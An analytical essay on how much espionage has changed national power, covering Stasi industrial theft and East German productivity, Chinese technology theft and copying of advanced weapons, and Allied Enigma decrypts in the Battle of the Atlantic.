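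> change in the TFP gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received in the past three years ÷ output) + η × (gap in patenting) − θ × (TFP gap at the start) + industry effect + year effect + error

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German TFP, so a fall of 0.01 means that the ratio fell by about 1%. Patents are a proxy for each country's own research. Controlling for the starting gap accounts for the tendency of backward industries to catch up anyway. The industry and year effects remove lasting differences between industries and shocks common to all of them. The regression therefore tests whether an industry closed the gap faster than usual after the Stasi had received unusually many items about it.

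The published estimate of ρ is −0.052, which means that one extra stolen item per million euros of output was associated with a productivity gap between East and West Germany about 5% smaller three years later. The inflow of items had a standard deviation of 1.4 per million euros across industries and years. An increase of one standard deviation narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points, the figure that ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) quotes.

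The Stasi chose its targets, so it may have sent spies into industries that East Germany was about to modernise anyway. Productivity gains from that investment could then be wrongly attributed to espionage. Glitz and Meyersson therefore used two instrumental variables, which are factors that change the amount of stolen information but should have no other connection with productivity.

The first method relies on informants who were already active in 1970. Most had specialised careers and couldn't easily move to another industry, so the Stasi changed its priorities mainly by recruiting new people. Glitz and Meyersson predicted each industry's inflow from what these informants had covered in 1970, which later planning could not have influenced. The second method uses informants who had been delivering at least 20 items a year and then stopped, perhaps because they retired, lost their jobs or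 feared arrest. Losing them cut the inflow for reasons usually unrelated to East German plans. This method would mislead if West German counterintelligence had concentrated on the fastest-advancing industries, but Glitz and Meyersson found no sign of that.

| Method | Published estimate of ρ | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary regression | −0.052 | 0.011 |
| Informants already active in 1970 | −0.072 | 0.150 |
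| Informants who stopped | −0.120 | 0.149 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if espionage had no effect. The p-values here come from a resampling method suited to data with few groups, here 16 industries. Both instruments give larger effects than the ordinary regression, which suggests that the Stasi tended to target industries that were falling behind. But with p-values of about 0.15, neither result is conclusive. In the online appendix, Glitz and Meyersson report a version with five-year periods, where the effect is smaller and the p-value is 0.30.

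The placebo tests are more reassuring. If the Stasi collected more whenever West German industry had more to steal, the amount it collected would also predict West Germany's performance relative to other countries. The 2017 draft tests this with 18 developed countries that received none of the stolen material. It finds no significant relationship for 17 of them and a weak one in the opposite direction for Luxembourg. Espionage probably raised East German productivity, but the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

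### Why the draft has a different number

The 2017 draft estimated that West Germany's lead would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without the espionage. That figure is not directly comparable with the published article's 13.3%, which is how much lower East Germany's relative level would have been.

In the draft, West German TFP in 1989 was 2.89 times East German TFP, and without espionage it would have been about 3.07 times as high, a 6.3% increase in the ratio (loosely described as "percentage points"). Equivalently, East German TFP would have been 32.6% of the West German level instead of 34.6%, or 5.9% lower. The published figure for that fall is 13.3%, which is equivalent to a 15.3% increase in the ratio of West to East German TFP. This is presumably why the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) says that spying kept East German productivity about 15%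 higher.

On a common scale, the estimate rose from 5.9% in the draft to 13.3% in the published version. Glitz and Meyersson had changed how they measured TFP, for instance by letting capital's share of output differ between industries and countries instead of fixing it at 33%. An intermediate draft, which the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* summarises, had 9.5%. Because the estimate changed this much with the same espionage records, it should be treated as approximate.

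### Which thefts paid

Most of the benefit came from a small number of items. From 1980 the Stasi graded part of what it received, and rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". In the draft, one of these had about 80 times the effect of an average item. The great majority of graded items received middle grades and had no detectable effect. Some items with low grades also seem to have helped, so the Stasi's evaluators may not have been very good at recognising what was useful.

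East Germany gained most from stolen technology where it was already close behind. The effect per item of stolen information was about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases with the narrowest gaps in total factor productivity as in the quarter with the widest, where the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, equipment and organisation needed to turn acquired knowledge into working products. For example, a chemical engineer who already runs a similar process can use a stolen improvement at once, whereas a factory that can't make the necessary machines gains much less from it.

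The Stasi concentrated on an industry in which East Germany was far behind. About two-thirds of the stolen items that matched an industry concerned computers and electronics, which had the fourth-widest average gap of the 16 industries. The draft calculates that without espionage, West German TFP in this industry would have been 6.6 times the East German level in 1989, rather than the actual 5.2. This calculation assumes that a stolen item had the same effect in every industry. If items were worth less where the gap was wide, it overstates how much electronics gained.

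### Success or failure?

Stolen technology also displaced East Germany's own research. In the draft, one extra stolen item per million euros of output was followed by 0.115 fewer East German patent applications per million euros over the next three years. A typical increase of 1.4 stolen items per million euros would therefore have cut patent applications by about 0.16 per million, roughly half their average level. West German patenting did not change. The patent figures may overstate the lost research, since a factory could hardly patent a process it had stolen, but a decline fits what historians had already found in the files.

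Kristie Macrakis, a historian who worked in the Stasi archives, concluded in her 2008 book *Seduced by Secrets* that the effort ultimately failed. She argued that the secrecy high-tech espionage requires conflicts with the openness science depends on, and that East Germany's ability to create its own technology suffered as it put more resources into stealing it. Glitz and Meyersson accept that theft crowded out research but still call the programme a success, because productivity was higher than it would have been without the theft.

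Their calculation assumes that without stolen technology East Germany would have done more research of its own, which would have made up about a quarter of the loss. However, this relies on an estimate of the benefit of East German patents that is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The calculation also covers only the years up to 1989, while there was still more to steal. Macrakis was asking whether East Germany became able to innovate, so the years after 1989 matter too, when its firms lost their supply of secrets and had to compete with Western companies that had decades of practice in research. Both verdicts can be right, because theft could raise output while it lasted and also leave the country less able to do without it.

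### How copying kept the bloc behind

Computing was one example of this dependence. IBM announced its System/360 family in 1964. By 1970 East German experts had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including a 360, and by 1973 the state firm Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. The Soviet Union and its allies adopted the IBM design for a common series called Ryad. This made sense in some ways, because compatible machines could run the large stock of software written for IBM's.

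IBM announced the System/370 in 1970, before the Soviet bloc's copies of the 360 were in full production, and the VPK soon asked for documents on the 370 so that Ryad could follow. A copier can start only once the original exists, and then needs years to work out how to make it. If copying takes six years and the leader brings out a new generation every six, the copier is always one generation behind, however good its spies are. To get ahead, it would need designers experienced in making their own choices, whom a copying programme doesn't train.

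Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they kept the equivalent of its part number. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected copying to get harder as chips became more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and also master manufacturing steps that the finished chip doesn't reveal.

In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the East German optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, which Toshiba was already mass-producing. Stasi sources delivered manufacturing information in May 1988, a sample in June and more of the technology at the start of September. That month Biermann presented East Germany's first 1-megabit chip to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, but it was a working sample, still far from being a product. In October 1989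 the chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, told the party leadership that East German microelectronics cost several times as much to make as the international standard. He said they needed subsidies of more than 3 billion marks a year, which was about twice the Stasi's estimate of what all its stolen technology was worth to the economy annually.

### Why the gain did not change the outcome

A 15% gain in productivity is large for an intelligence service to produce, but small compared with the gap between East and West Germany. By the draft's measure, East German TFP was about 35% of the West German level in 1989. Without the espionage, it would have been 13.3% lower, or about 30%. East Germany would then have been poorer and might have reached its political crisis a little sooner, but it's hard to see how the extra five percentage points could have saved the government once people were leaving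 in large numbers and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

The Soviet Union probably gained proportionally less than East Germany. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* points out that East German spies shared a language and culture with their targets, and that the two German economies had more in common than the Soviet and American ones. The 400 million roubles Soviet ministries claimed to have saved in 1980 came to less than 1% of the CIA's estimate of Soviet defence spending. Better radars and missiles mattered to the military balance, and a war might have shown how much. But the Soviet Union already had the nuclear arsenal and huge army that made it a superpower, and it lost that position for economic and political reasons that better radars did not address.

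The Soviet bloc stole more in computing than in any other field, but it did not catch up. Weiss puts the Soviet lag in the 1970s at more than a decade. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, later put it at 15 years. On the scale used for the earlier cases, the theft of Western technology changed what the Cold War cost the Soviet bloc and perhaps shifted its end by a few years, but it probably did not change the outcome.

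## Chinese technology theft and the difficulty of copying advanced weapons

The Soviet bloc stole Western technology for decades and never caught up. China has stolen a great deal too, much of it by hacking, and it has nearly caught up in some weapons. Theft may not explain this, because China also bought foreign technology, attracted foreign factories and spent heavily on its own research.

Theft can also shift the balance by weakening the victim. If one state's capability is 100 and another's is 60, a 10% gain to the weaker state changes the ratio about as much as a 9% loss to the stronger one. The evidence on losses is much better than on gains because American companies publish accounts, unlike the Chinese air force.

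### What American firms lose

Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 disclosed cases of espionage against US firms from court files, government announcements, company statements and news reports. China benefited in about 80% of them. In 126 cases the thief delivered the information to someone who could use it, and in the other 38 the attempt failed. Semiconductor firms were the most frequent targets, but some of the secrets were ordinary. A manager at the sprinkler maker Orbit Irrigation gave its pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut the company.

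To estimate the damage, Kao and Tadepalli ran an event study, which follows each victim for several years before and after the theft:

> log(revenue) = firm effect + industry-and-year effect + effect of being k years past the theft + error

The firm and industry-and-year effects serve the same purpose as the industry and year effects in the East German study, so the estimates measure how a victim changed relative to its own competitors. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were both about 40% lower than they would otherwise have been, and the reductions lasted up to a decade.

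As with the Stasi, the choice of targets could distort the result, for example if Chinese firms steal mainly from companies whose markets they are about to enter anyway. If that explained the losses, companies that were targeted but kept their secrets should have declined too. Valspar, a paint company, was one of these. A technical director there copied trade secrets to take to a new job with a rival in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them.

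Over all the years after the event, revenue was on average 24% lower at firms that lost their secrets and 5% lower at firms that kept them. The 5% decline is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the estimate is imprecise because so few thefts failed, and its 95% confidence interval extends to a 24% decline. Kao and Tadepalli report a p-value of 0.003 for the difference between the two groups, although the standard errors in their table would give about 0.11 if the two estimates were independent. For research spending, the p-value is 0.27. The failed thefts are therefore moderately good evidence that theft reduced revenue and weak evidence that it reduced research spending. A company that catches a thief in time may also be better run than one that doesn't.

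Kao and Tadepalli could study only thefts that were detected and disclosed. A company may discover a theft because a rival has started selling its product, and prosecutors may prefer cases with large losses. Either would skew the sample toward unusually damaging thefts. The revenue losses came entirely from cases in which the victim claimed above-median damages, so the 40% figure can't be assumed to hold for every intrusion. But if some competitors in the comparison group had also lost secrets without detecting it, the study would understate the damage.

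### Whether China gained what they lost

Kao and Tadepalli could link only 27 cases to a publicly traded recipient, so they looked for Chinese gains in trade statistics. Ten years after the first theft in a sector, US exports in that sector were down 60% and global exports 10%. Chinese exports fell at first and then recovered, with no net rise.

The 60% fall in sector exports looks too large. In the same study, the victims' own exports fell by about 70% relative to other firms in their industry, and those other firms showed no effect. So a sector's exports would fall by 60% only if the victims had supplied about 86% of them. That is a very high share, even though some sectors had several victims and the victims were often industry leaders. Something other than theft probably also hurt US exports in these sectors.

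The result for China is even less reliable, because Chinese exports rose in sectors where the thefts had failed. Those sectors probably differed in other ways from the ones where theft succeeded, which is a likelier explanation than successful theft holding exports back. If so, the comparison can't show whether China gained.

Export figures also leave out goods that China sells at home or supplies to its armed forces. The omission could be large, since 88% of the targeted industries make goods with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47% of all industries. The effect on the strategic balance also depends on which American firms shrink. Lost research at a chip company might weaken American power considerably, whereas a paint company's lost revenue makes little difference.

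### Why a stolen blueprint is not enough

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons have become too complex to copy from stolen files. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Every part has to work with the others, and tiny errors can ruin the result. Three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface are enough to make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

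Copying therefore now requires much more absorptive capacity, and of a more specialised kind. Before the First World War, a factory that made sewing machines or bicycles already had much of the equipment and skill to make cars, and during the war carmakers moved quickly into aircraft and tanks. A modern car factory has no use for supersonic wind tunnels or stealth coatings, so a country that wants them for a fighter has to develop them specially and train people to use them. In American shipbuilding, a worker needs six to eight years to reach 90% of full productivity.

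The Soviet Union ran into this problem when the American spy John Walker's ring helped it learn how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers. Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them, so in the early 1980s the Soviets bought better ones from a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export controls. A state that steals technology can sometimes buy the equipment it lacks to reproduce it. Robert Farley, a political scientist, makes a related point in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), arguing that anti-proliferation treaties exist because technical barriers alone do not stop weapons from spreading.

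The other consequence of complexity is that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it from experience and cannot fully write it down. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may see at once that one design will be easier to build than another, without being able to explain why. The blueprint records the design the engineers chose, but usually not the fifty they rejected or what went wrong with each. (This matters less when the file is itself the product, as with some software or an AI model.)

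Tacit knowledge is also spread across organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so even a very senior defector could bring only a small part of the team's knowledge. The country that developed a technology can also lose this knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experienced staff had left.

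### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test their theory by comparing two rising powers, Germany and China. Germany set out to match Britain's HMS Dreadnought, commissioned in 1906, which made every older battleship obsolete. China set out to match the American F-22, a stealth fighter that had no equal when it entered service in 2005.

| | Germany and the Dreadnought | China and the F-22 |
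| --- | --- | --- |
| Experience at the start | Little more than ten years of building warships | Assembling foreign aircraft and building Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s |
| Access to the rival's knowledge | Limited, and the navy ignored much of it | Hacked files, foreign partners, imported engines and the wreck of an American F-117 |
| Result | A comparable battleship in three to five years | After about twenty years, a fighter still inferior in 2019 |

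At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German ships fired almost as accurately as British ones, hitting with 2.3% of their shells against 2.45%. China's J-20, by contrast, entered service in 2017 with underpowered engines and a shape that radar could detect from the sides and rear. China spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015.

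The contrast between Germany and China may partly reflect how far each country was behind the leader, rather than how much harder copying had become. Germany had little experience with battleships, but it had Krupp's steelworks and an excellent chemical industry, which Gilli and Gilli credit for its superior armour and shells. China in the 1990s was far behind in nearly everything a stealth fighter requires. Farley objects that the Dreadnought combined existing technologies, and thinks guided weapons, which China has mastered, are a better comparison. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China lagged in engines and software as well as stealth, and that a single-engine fighter cannot tolerate even a 0.1% chance of engine failure.

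They also argue that China saved little time, since the F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years. But the United States started with the world's best aircraft industry, while China started with copies of old Soviet jets. Without foreign help, China might have needed thirty years or might have given up. Nobody has been able to estimate how China would have progressed without the stolen files, so the time it saved is unknown.

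### The C-17 files

In the best-documented theft of aircraft designs, Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, worked with Chinese military officers from 2008 to 2014. Even stealing the designs required someone who understood aircraft. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced* describes how they divided the work. Su suggested which companies and people to target. A hacker then broke in and emailed Su lists of the accessible folders, and Su marked the ones worth stealing. Su translated some of the contents, and the group wrote reports on their value for the Chinese General Staff.

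According to The Register (2016), the stolen data included a claimed 630,000 files, or 65 gigabytes, on Boeing's C-17 military transport. Security Affairs' *Chinese hacker sentenced* quotes an email in which Su wrote that the data would let China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". He was trying to sell the data, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

China's large transport, the Y-20, first flew in January 2013, about three years after the likely date of the Boeing intrusion. It resembles the C-17, but China had started the project several years before the theft, so the files probably came too late to determine the basic layout. They could still have helped engineers solve particular problems or check their work, as stolen papers did for Kurchatov.

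The C-17 files did not give China an engine for the Y-20. The first version flew on Russian engines, and Janes' *Chinese WS20 engine likely entering operational service* shows a Chinese replacement arriving only on a later version. If China had been unable to buy the Russian engines, the Y-20 would have had to wait for a Chinese one, and the files would have saved very little time.

The evidence on fighters is vaguer. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. In 2016 Senator Joe Manchin complained that China's J-20 mirrored the F-22 and its J-31 the F-35. *Chinese Man Pleads Guilty to Stealing US Military Aircraft Data* (2016) quotes Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary, replying that stolen contractor data "has helped them develop systems". Work was in a position to know, but he didn't say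 which systems or how much the data helped. Whatever the files contributed, they did not bring the J-35, which grew out of the J-31, into production quickly. It was still in early production in late 2025, some fourteen years after the last of those thefts.

### Chinese fighters since 2019

China's air force has improved a great deal since Gilli and Gilli wrote that it would not erode American superiority "any time soon". *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and about 300 by mid-2025, with annual production rising from around 20 to around 120. FlightGlobal (2026) gives a more cautious estimate of up to 100 a year, based partly on satellite images of the factory. The United States built fewer than 200 F-22s in total and stopped in 2011.

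Quality has improved as well. *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the new J-20A, which RUSI calls "technologically mature", made its flying debut at a rehearsal for the Zhuhai airshow on 4 December 2026. The manufacturer had released pictures of a J-20A in January 2026. Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) reports that the aircraft pictured was flying with the long-delayed WS-15 engine. That was nearly nine years after the J-20 entered service and more than twenty after the F-22 did.

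Gilli and Gilli were right that engines would be very hard to copy, but their forecast was too confident. They accepted that China might eventually close the gap, but argued that it could not do so at a fraction of the usual time and cost. That narrower claim still looks right. China seems to have caught up mostly by spending a lot of money over a long time, while the United States had stopped making the F-22.

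China has also been flying prototypes of two tailless fighters, which Western analysts call the J-36 and J-50. It had no comparable foreign fighter in service to copy. Stolen research may have helped with parts of the designs, but China must now have designers who can make their own choices. The Soviet bloc's copying of IBM computers failed to produce such designers.

### Whether the same file is now worth more

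If a country's ability to absorb foreign technology limits what it can use from theft, each theft should become more valuable to China as its industry advances. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, James Lewis's 2014 testimony to the USCC, a US congressional commission, already attributed better Chinese weapons to improved manufacturing and foreign technology, some of it stolen. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) likewise credits much of China's military progress to a strategy of absorbing foreign inventions through purchase, reverse engineering and theft. The East German records are consistent with this, since stolen items helped most in industries that were already close behind the West.

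China has also acquired tacit knowledge, which hackers can't download, by paying experienced people to teach it in person. Russian specialists trained Chinese workers to build the Su-27 fighter, and RUSI reports that significant numbers of experienced former Western aircrew have trained Chinese pilots. Engineers who have had such teachers can make better use of a stolen design.

But a stronger research base also makes theft less necessary. In 2005 Chinese engineers might have been unable to make advanced turbine blades even with a stolen file describing them. In 2026 they might use the same file within months, but they might also have found the answer themselves within a year. So China can probably use more of each file than it could in 2005, though the file may save less time on each problem. The most valuable files would be those on problems that Chinese engineers are equipped to solve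 but have been stuck on for years, as they were with the WS-15.

Some uses of a stolen design require much less capacity than copying it. A country that cannot build an F-35 may still learn from stolen files how the aircraft appears on different radars, and adjust its air defences accordingly. The United States would then lose some of its advantage even if China never built a copy.

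## Enigma, the Battle of the Atlantic and the length of the war

A submarine's position is out of date within hours, whereas a stolen aircraft design can stay useful for decades. In the Battle of the Atlantic (1939–1945), German submarines, called U-boats, tried to cut the sea routes that supplied Britain and sank about 2,750 merchant and passenger ships. Admiral Karl Dönitz wanted many boats to attack the same convoy, so he had to direct them by radio from shore, and they had to report what they found. The Germans enciphered these messages with Enigma, and from 1941 Bletchley Park read many of them.

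### From a radio signal to a new course

An Enigma machine looked like a typewriter. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a row of wired wheels, called rotors, and lit up a different letter. At least one rotor turned with every key press, so the same letter came out differently each time. To read the message, the receiver needed the day's settings, including which rotors to use and in what order.

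Listening stations around the Atlantic took down the signals and sent them to Bletchley Park. To find the settings, codebreakers started with a "crib", a phrase they guessed was in the message. Some weather reports, for example, always began with the same words. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, which ruled out many positions for the crib. Electromechanical machines called bombes then tested the possible settings and rejected those that could not have turned the guessed words into the intercepted letters.

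Naval Enigma was harder to break than the air force version, and the codebreakers first needed captured documents. Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park before he became its historian, suspected that German trawlers off Iceland carried Enigma material. The Royal Navy captured two trawlers in 1941 and took more papers from a submarine, U-110 (Langhorne, 2017, *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*).

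Once they had the settings, staff deciphered and translated the messages and sent them to the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre in London, which plotted the U-boats and recommended new courses for the convoys. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, uses convoy SC 48 to show how fast this process could be. On the morning of 12 October 1941, Bletchley Park found the settings for 10 October and began deciphering at 8:30. At 10:40 it told London about four U-boats threatening the convoy. London advised Washington at 11:10, and at 13:15 the convoy received orders to change course.

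Three days later U-553 met the same convoy by chance, and three ships sank. Bletchley Park read the orders to U-553 and the boats around it, but 26 hours too late.

### How delay destroyed the value of a decrypt

A decrypted report usually placed a U-boat in a square 11 km across. Without decrypts, the Allies could take bearings on a radio signal from several stations, but this typically narrowed the position only to about 10,000 square miles. The decrypt's advantage was brief, because a U-boat travelling at 10 knots can be anywhere within 60 nautical miles after six hours, an area of about 11,000 square miles. Doubling the delay makes the area four times as large. Dönitz's orders stayed useful longer because the Allies could learn from them where U-boats were going to be.

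Oehlen tested the effect of delays in codebreaking by comparing odd and even dates. The Germans changed part of the Enigma settings only on odd dates, so the codebreakers had less to find on even dates. In 1944 and 1945 they broke the even-day settings about eight hours faster, when the average time was 30 hours. U-boats also hit 23% fewer merchant ships on even days. This evidence is only suggestive, because the absolute difference between odd and even days was about as large when the Allies could not read the messages at all. Losses were much higher then, so the difference was only 6% of the average and could easily have been chance.

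The longest delay began in February 1942, when the Atlantic U-boats received a version of Enigma with a fourth rotor. The extra rotor could be set to any of 26 positions, so the existing bombes might need 26 times as long to test every possibility. Bletchley Park read almost none of the Atlantic U-boat traffic for ten months. It was able to read the traffic again after British sailors took a new weather codebook from the sinking U-559 in October, an operation in which two of them died. The book supplied cribs, and for weather signals the U-boat operators set the fourth rotor so that the machine worked like the old three-rotor version.

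Monthly shipping losses were two to three times higher during the blackout, but the fourth rotor explains only part of this. Russell (1980), in *Ultra and the Campaign Against the U-Boats in World War II*, describes the heavy losses off the American east coast, which began in January, before the rotor change. Many ships sailed alone, and the coast had few escorts or aircraft. The US Navy had some warning that the U-boats were coming but made little use of it, partly because it had no equivalent of the centre in London.

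The effect is easier to see at the end of the blackout. In January 1943 the Allies could again tell where the U-boats were, and they rerouted some convoys. The U-boats found only one convoy in the first two weeks of the month. Dönitz wrote in his war diary that he could not understand why the British had kept to almost the same routes for six months.

### What happened after the Allies read a position

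Oehlen built a much better test from 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages, dating from December 1942 to the end of the war. Software extracted each U-boat's name and the date from scans of the messages, and noted whether the message gave a position. He matched this data to the patrols and victims of 676 U-boats. On about one patrol day in ten, a U-boat had revealed its position to the Allies.

He then ran an event study like the one on American firms that lost trade secrets, but measured in days instead of years. He compared each exposed U-boat with others on patrol at the same time whose positions the Allies had not read that day or in the previous five. Before the message, sinkings by the two groups followed similar trends. For at least five days afterwards, the exposed U-boats sank 0.72 fewer ships per hundred days at sea, a fall of about 80% relative to the average of 0.89 for all U-boats.

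The most likely explanation for the fall in sinkings is that convoys steered around the U-boat, though Oehlen did not observe the course changes. A U-boat might also have reported its position because it was out of torpedoes and going home, and so would have sunk fewer ships anyway. This is less likely because the result held when he gave more weight to comparison boats with similar patrol lengths and locations, and because decrypted messages that contained no position had almost no effect on sinkings.

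An older study, the Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*, found no such effect. This top-secret US Navy report from about 1952 looked at groups of U-boats instead of single boats. The groups found a convoy in 16 of 20 cases when the Allies had timely decrypts about them, and in 15 of 17 when the decrypts came late or not at all. These figures are too crude to contradict Oehlen, because a group that eventually found one convoy may have missed several others that had steered around it.

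Oehlen estimates that decrypts saved 421 merchant ships between December 1942 and the end of the war. Most of that comes from one multiplication:

> 0.0072 ships per day × 6 days × 7,443 revealed positions ≈ 322 ships

He attributes the other 99 to sinking U-boats that would otherwise have kept attacking. U-boats sank 601 merchant ships in that period, so decrypts prevented about 40% of the losses that would have occurred without them.

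The figure of 322 is probably too high. U-boats that sent weather reports or followed a convoy often revealed their positions several days running, so some of the six-day periods overlap and the formula counts the same days twice. Other evidence still points to a large effect. In the four months after the code was broken, German submarines sank about 32% fewer ships than expected from the record of Italian and Japanese submarines, whose messages were not affected. The Operations Evaluation Group's figures also show that U-boats found convoys about 40% less efficiently in early 1943 than in late 1942, excluding convoys on which the Germans had useful decrypts of their own. More air patrols may explain some of that decline.

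### Using the secret without losing it

The decrypts did much less to sink U-boats. Five days after a message revealed its position, a U-boat was only 1.1 percentage points less likely to have survived than one in the comparison group. The Allies therefore sank about one extra U-boat for every 90 positions they read.

Finding a U-boat was difficult even with a recent position, but protecting the source was probably part of the reason too. Dönitz knew exactly how many U-boats he had lost and roughly where, but he could not know how many convoys he would have found if they had kept to their original courses, so sinking U-boats was much more likely to make him suspicious than rerouting ships. The Admiralty ordered that no operation put the source at risk, and commanders sometimes waited until an aircraft or a radio bearing could plausibly explain how they had found a target. The British also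 spread a rumour that they had a new radar with a very long range.

Oehlen's figures can be used to estimate roughly how cautious the Allies should have been in acting on decrypts. The decrypts helped to sink about 80 U-boats, each of which would have gone on to sink 1.2 ships on average, while rerouting saved about 11 ships a month. The Allies would therefore have lost about 110 more ships in another ten-month blackout. An attack certain to sink a U-boat was worth making only if it raised the risk of such a blackout by less than about 1 percentage point. With a month of the war left, the limit would have been about 11 percentage points.

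The Allies behaved roughly as this predicts. Decrypts led to more U-boat sinkings in 1944 and 1945 than earlier, and nearly all the extra sinkings involved commanders with above-average records. The effect was also larger in waters where the Americans operated. They had less to lose than Britain if the Atlantic route failed, and an American intelligence officer recalled that they used Ultra more aggressively. But the Allies also had better aircraft and radar late in the war, and more skilful commanders may have taken more risks. So Oehlen's results are consistent with deliberate restraint but don't prove it.

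The British may have helped cause the 1942 blackout by using Enigma decrypts too freely. In June 1941 the Royal Navy used decrypts to destroy much of the fleet that supplied German vessels at sea. The German naval staff investigated and blamed spies and chance. Russell doubts that everyone on the staff believed this, and eight months after the sinkings the U-boats had the fourth rotor. Dönitz worried about the cipher throughout the war, but his experts kept reassuring him.

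### The German codebreakers

Germany was reading Allied messages at the same time. Its naval codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, had partly reconstructed the cipher that the British, Americans and Canadians used for convoys, and learned sailing dates, meeting points and changes of course from it. Using the B-Dienst's captured weekly reports, the Operations Evaluation Group found that the service had useful decrypts on 37% of North Atlantic convoys in the second half of 1942 and 72% between January and May 1943.

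The worst result for the Allies came in March 1943. The B-Dienst read an order diverting convoy HX 229, and within hours Dönitz cancelled his previous instructions and sent his U-boats the other way. They sank 22 ships from HX 229 and a nearby convoy, SC 122. American codebreakers, who were reading Dönitz's messages, noticed how quickly he had reacted and became convinced that the Germans had broken the Allied cipher. The Allies changed it in June.

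Behrens (1954), in *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication*, estimated what the leak had cost. Behrens measured the U-boats' contact rate as the area of ocean that each one effectively searched in a day, using this formula:

> convoys found = area searched per U-boat per day × U-boat days × convoys at sea ÷ total area

For the 39 convoys linked to decrypts in Dönitz's war diary, the rate was 3,950 square miles a day. For the other 227 it was 1,900, so usable decrypts roughly doubled the contact rate. Behrens then assumed that without decrypts the U-boats would have searched at the lower rate throughout. On that assumption, they would have found 78 convoys instead of 91 and sunk about 199 ships instead of 263. This is the basis for the study's estimate that the leak probably led to the loss of more than 60 ships.

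That number depends heavily on the lower rate. When many U-boats were chasing convoys they had learned about from decrypts, fewer were left to find others, which lowered the rate for those. In late 1942, when this happened less, the rate was 2,500 square miles. Putting 2,500 into the formula gives 263 sinkings, exactly the number that occurred, which would mean the leak caused no additional sinkings. This probably understates the leak's effect, because Allied defences improved in 1943 and the U-boats could not have kept up the 1942 rate.

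The earlier report used the B-Dienst's records and found useful decrypts on 98 convoys. U-boats found 49% of these, compared with 26% of the others. The report attributed the loss of about 100 ships to the decrypts, a figure that comes from applying the other convoys' loss rate to all 266. The actual number was probably in the dozens, but neither study can establish it.

For the first five months of 1943 each side was reading the other's messages. The Allies would learn where a group of U-boats was waiting and order a convoy to go around it. The B-Dienst might then read that order, and Dönitz would move his U-boats. If the Allies read his new orders in time, they could divert the convoy again. But between March and May they deciphered only about a third of his messages within a day, and U-boats on the surface were faster than most convoys.

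The Operations Evaluation Group's estimates show how far the two leaks offset each other. The group's definitions differ slightly from Behrens's, but its figures are also in square miles searched per U-boat per day.

| Period | Convoys on which the Germans had no useful decrypts | Convoys Dönitz selected using decrypts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 1942, when the Allies could not read Enigma | 2,450 | 8,400 |
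| January to May 1943, when the Allies read it with delays | 1,400 | 3,400 |

Ultra reduced the German advantage against selected convoys, but the U-boats still found them more easily than they had found ordinary convoys in 1942. The 8,400 figure is based on only three convoys, and Dönitz would have selected convoys that his U-boats could reach, so his decrypts probably had a smaller effect than the figure suggests.

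### What turned the battle in May 1943

Behrens gives the losses on each side in the North Atlantic that spring:

| Month in 1943 | Allied ships sunk | U-boats sunk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 36 | 10 |
| March | 48 | 6 |
| April | 20 | 10 |
| May | 19 | 34 |

Dönitz withdrew his U-boats from the North Atlantic convoy routes on 24 May because they could no longer attack convoys without unacceptable losses. They could still find convoys, since the B-Dienst had useful decrypts on 17 of the 20 that sailed that month.

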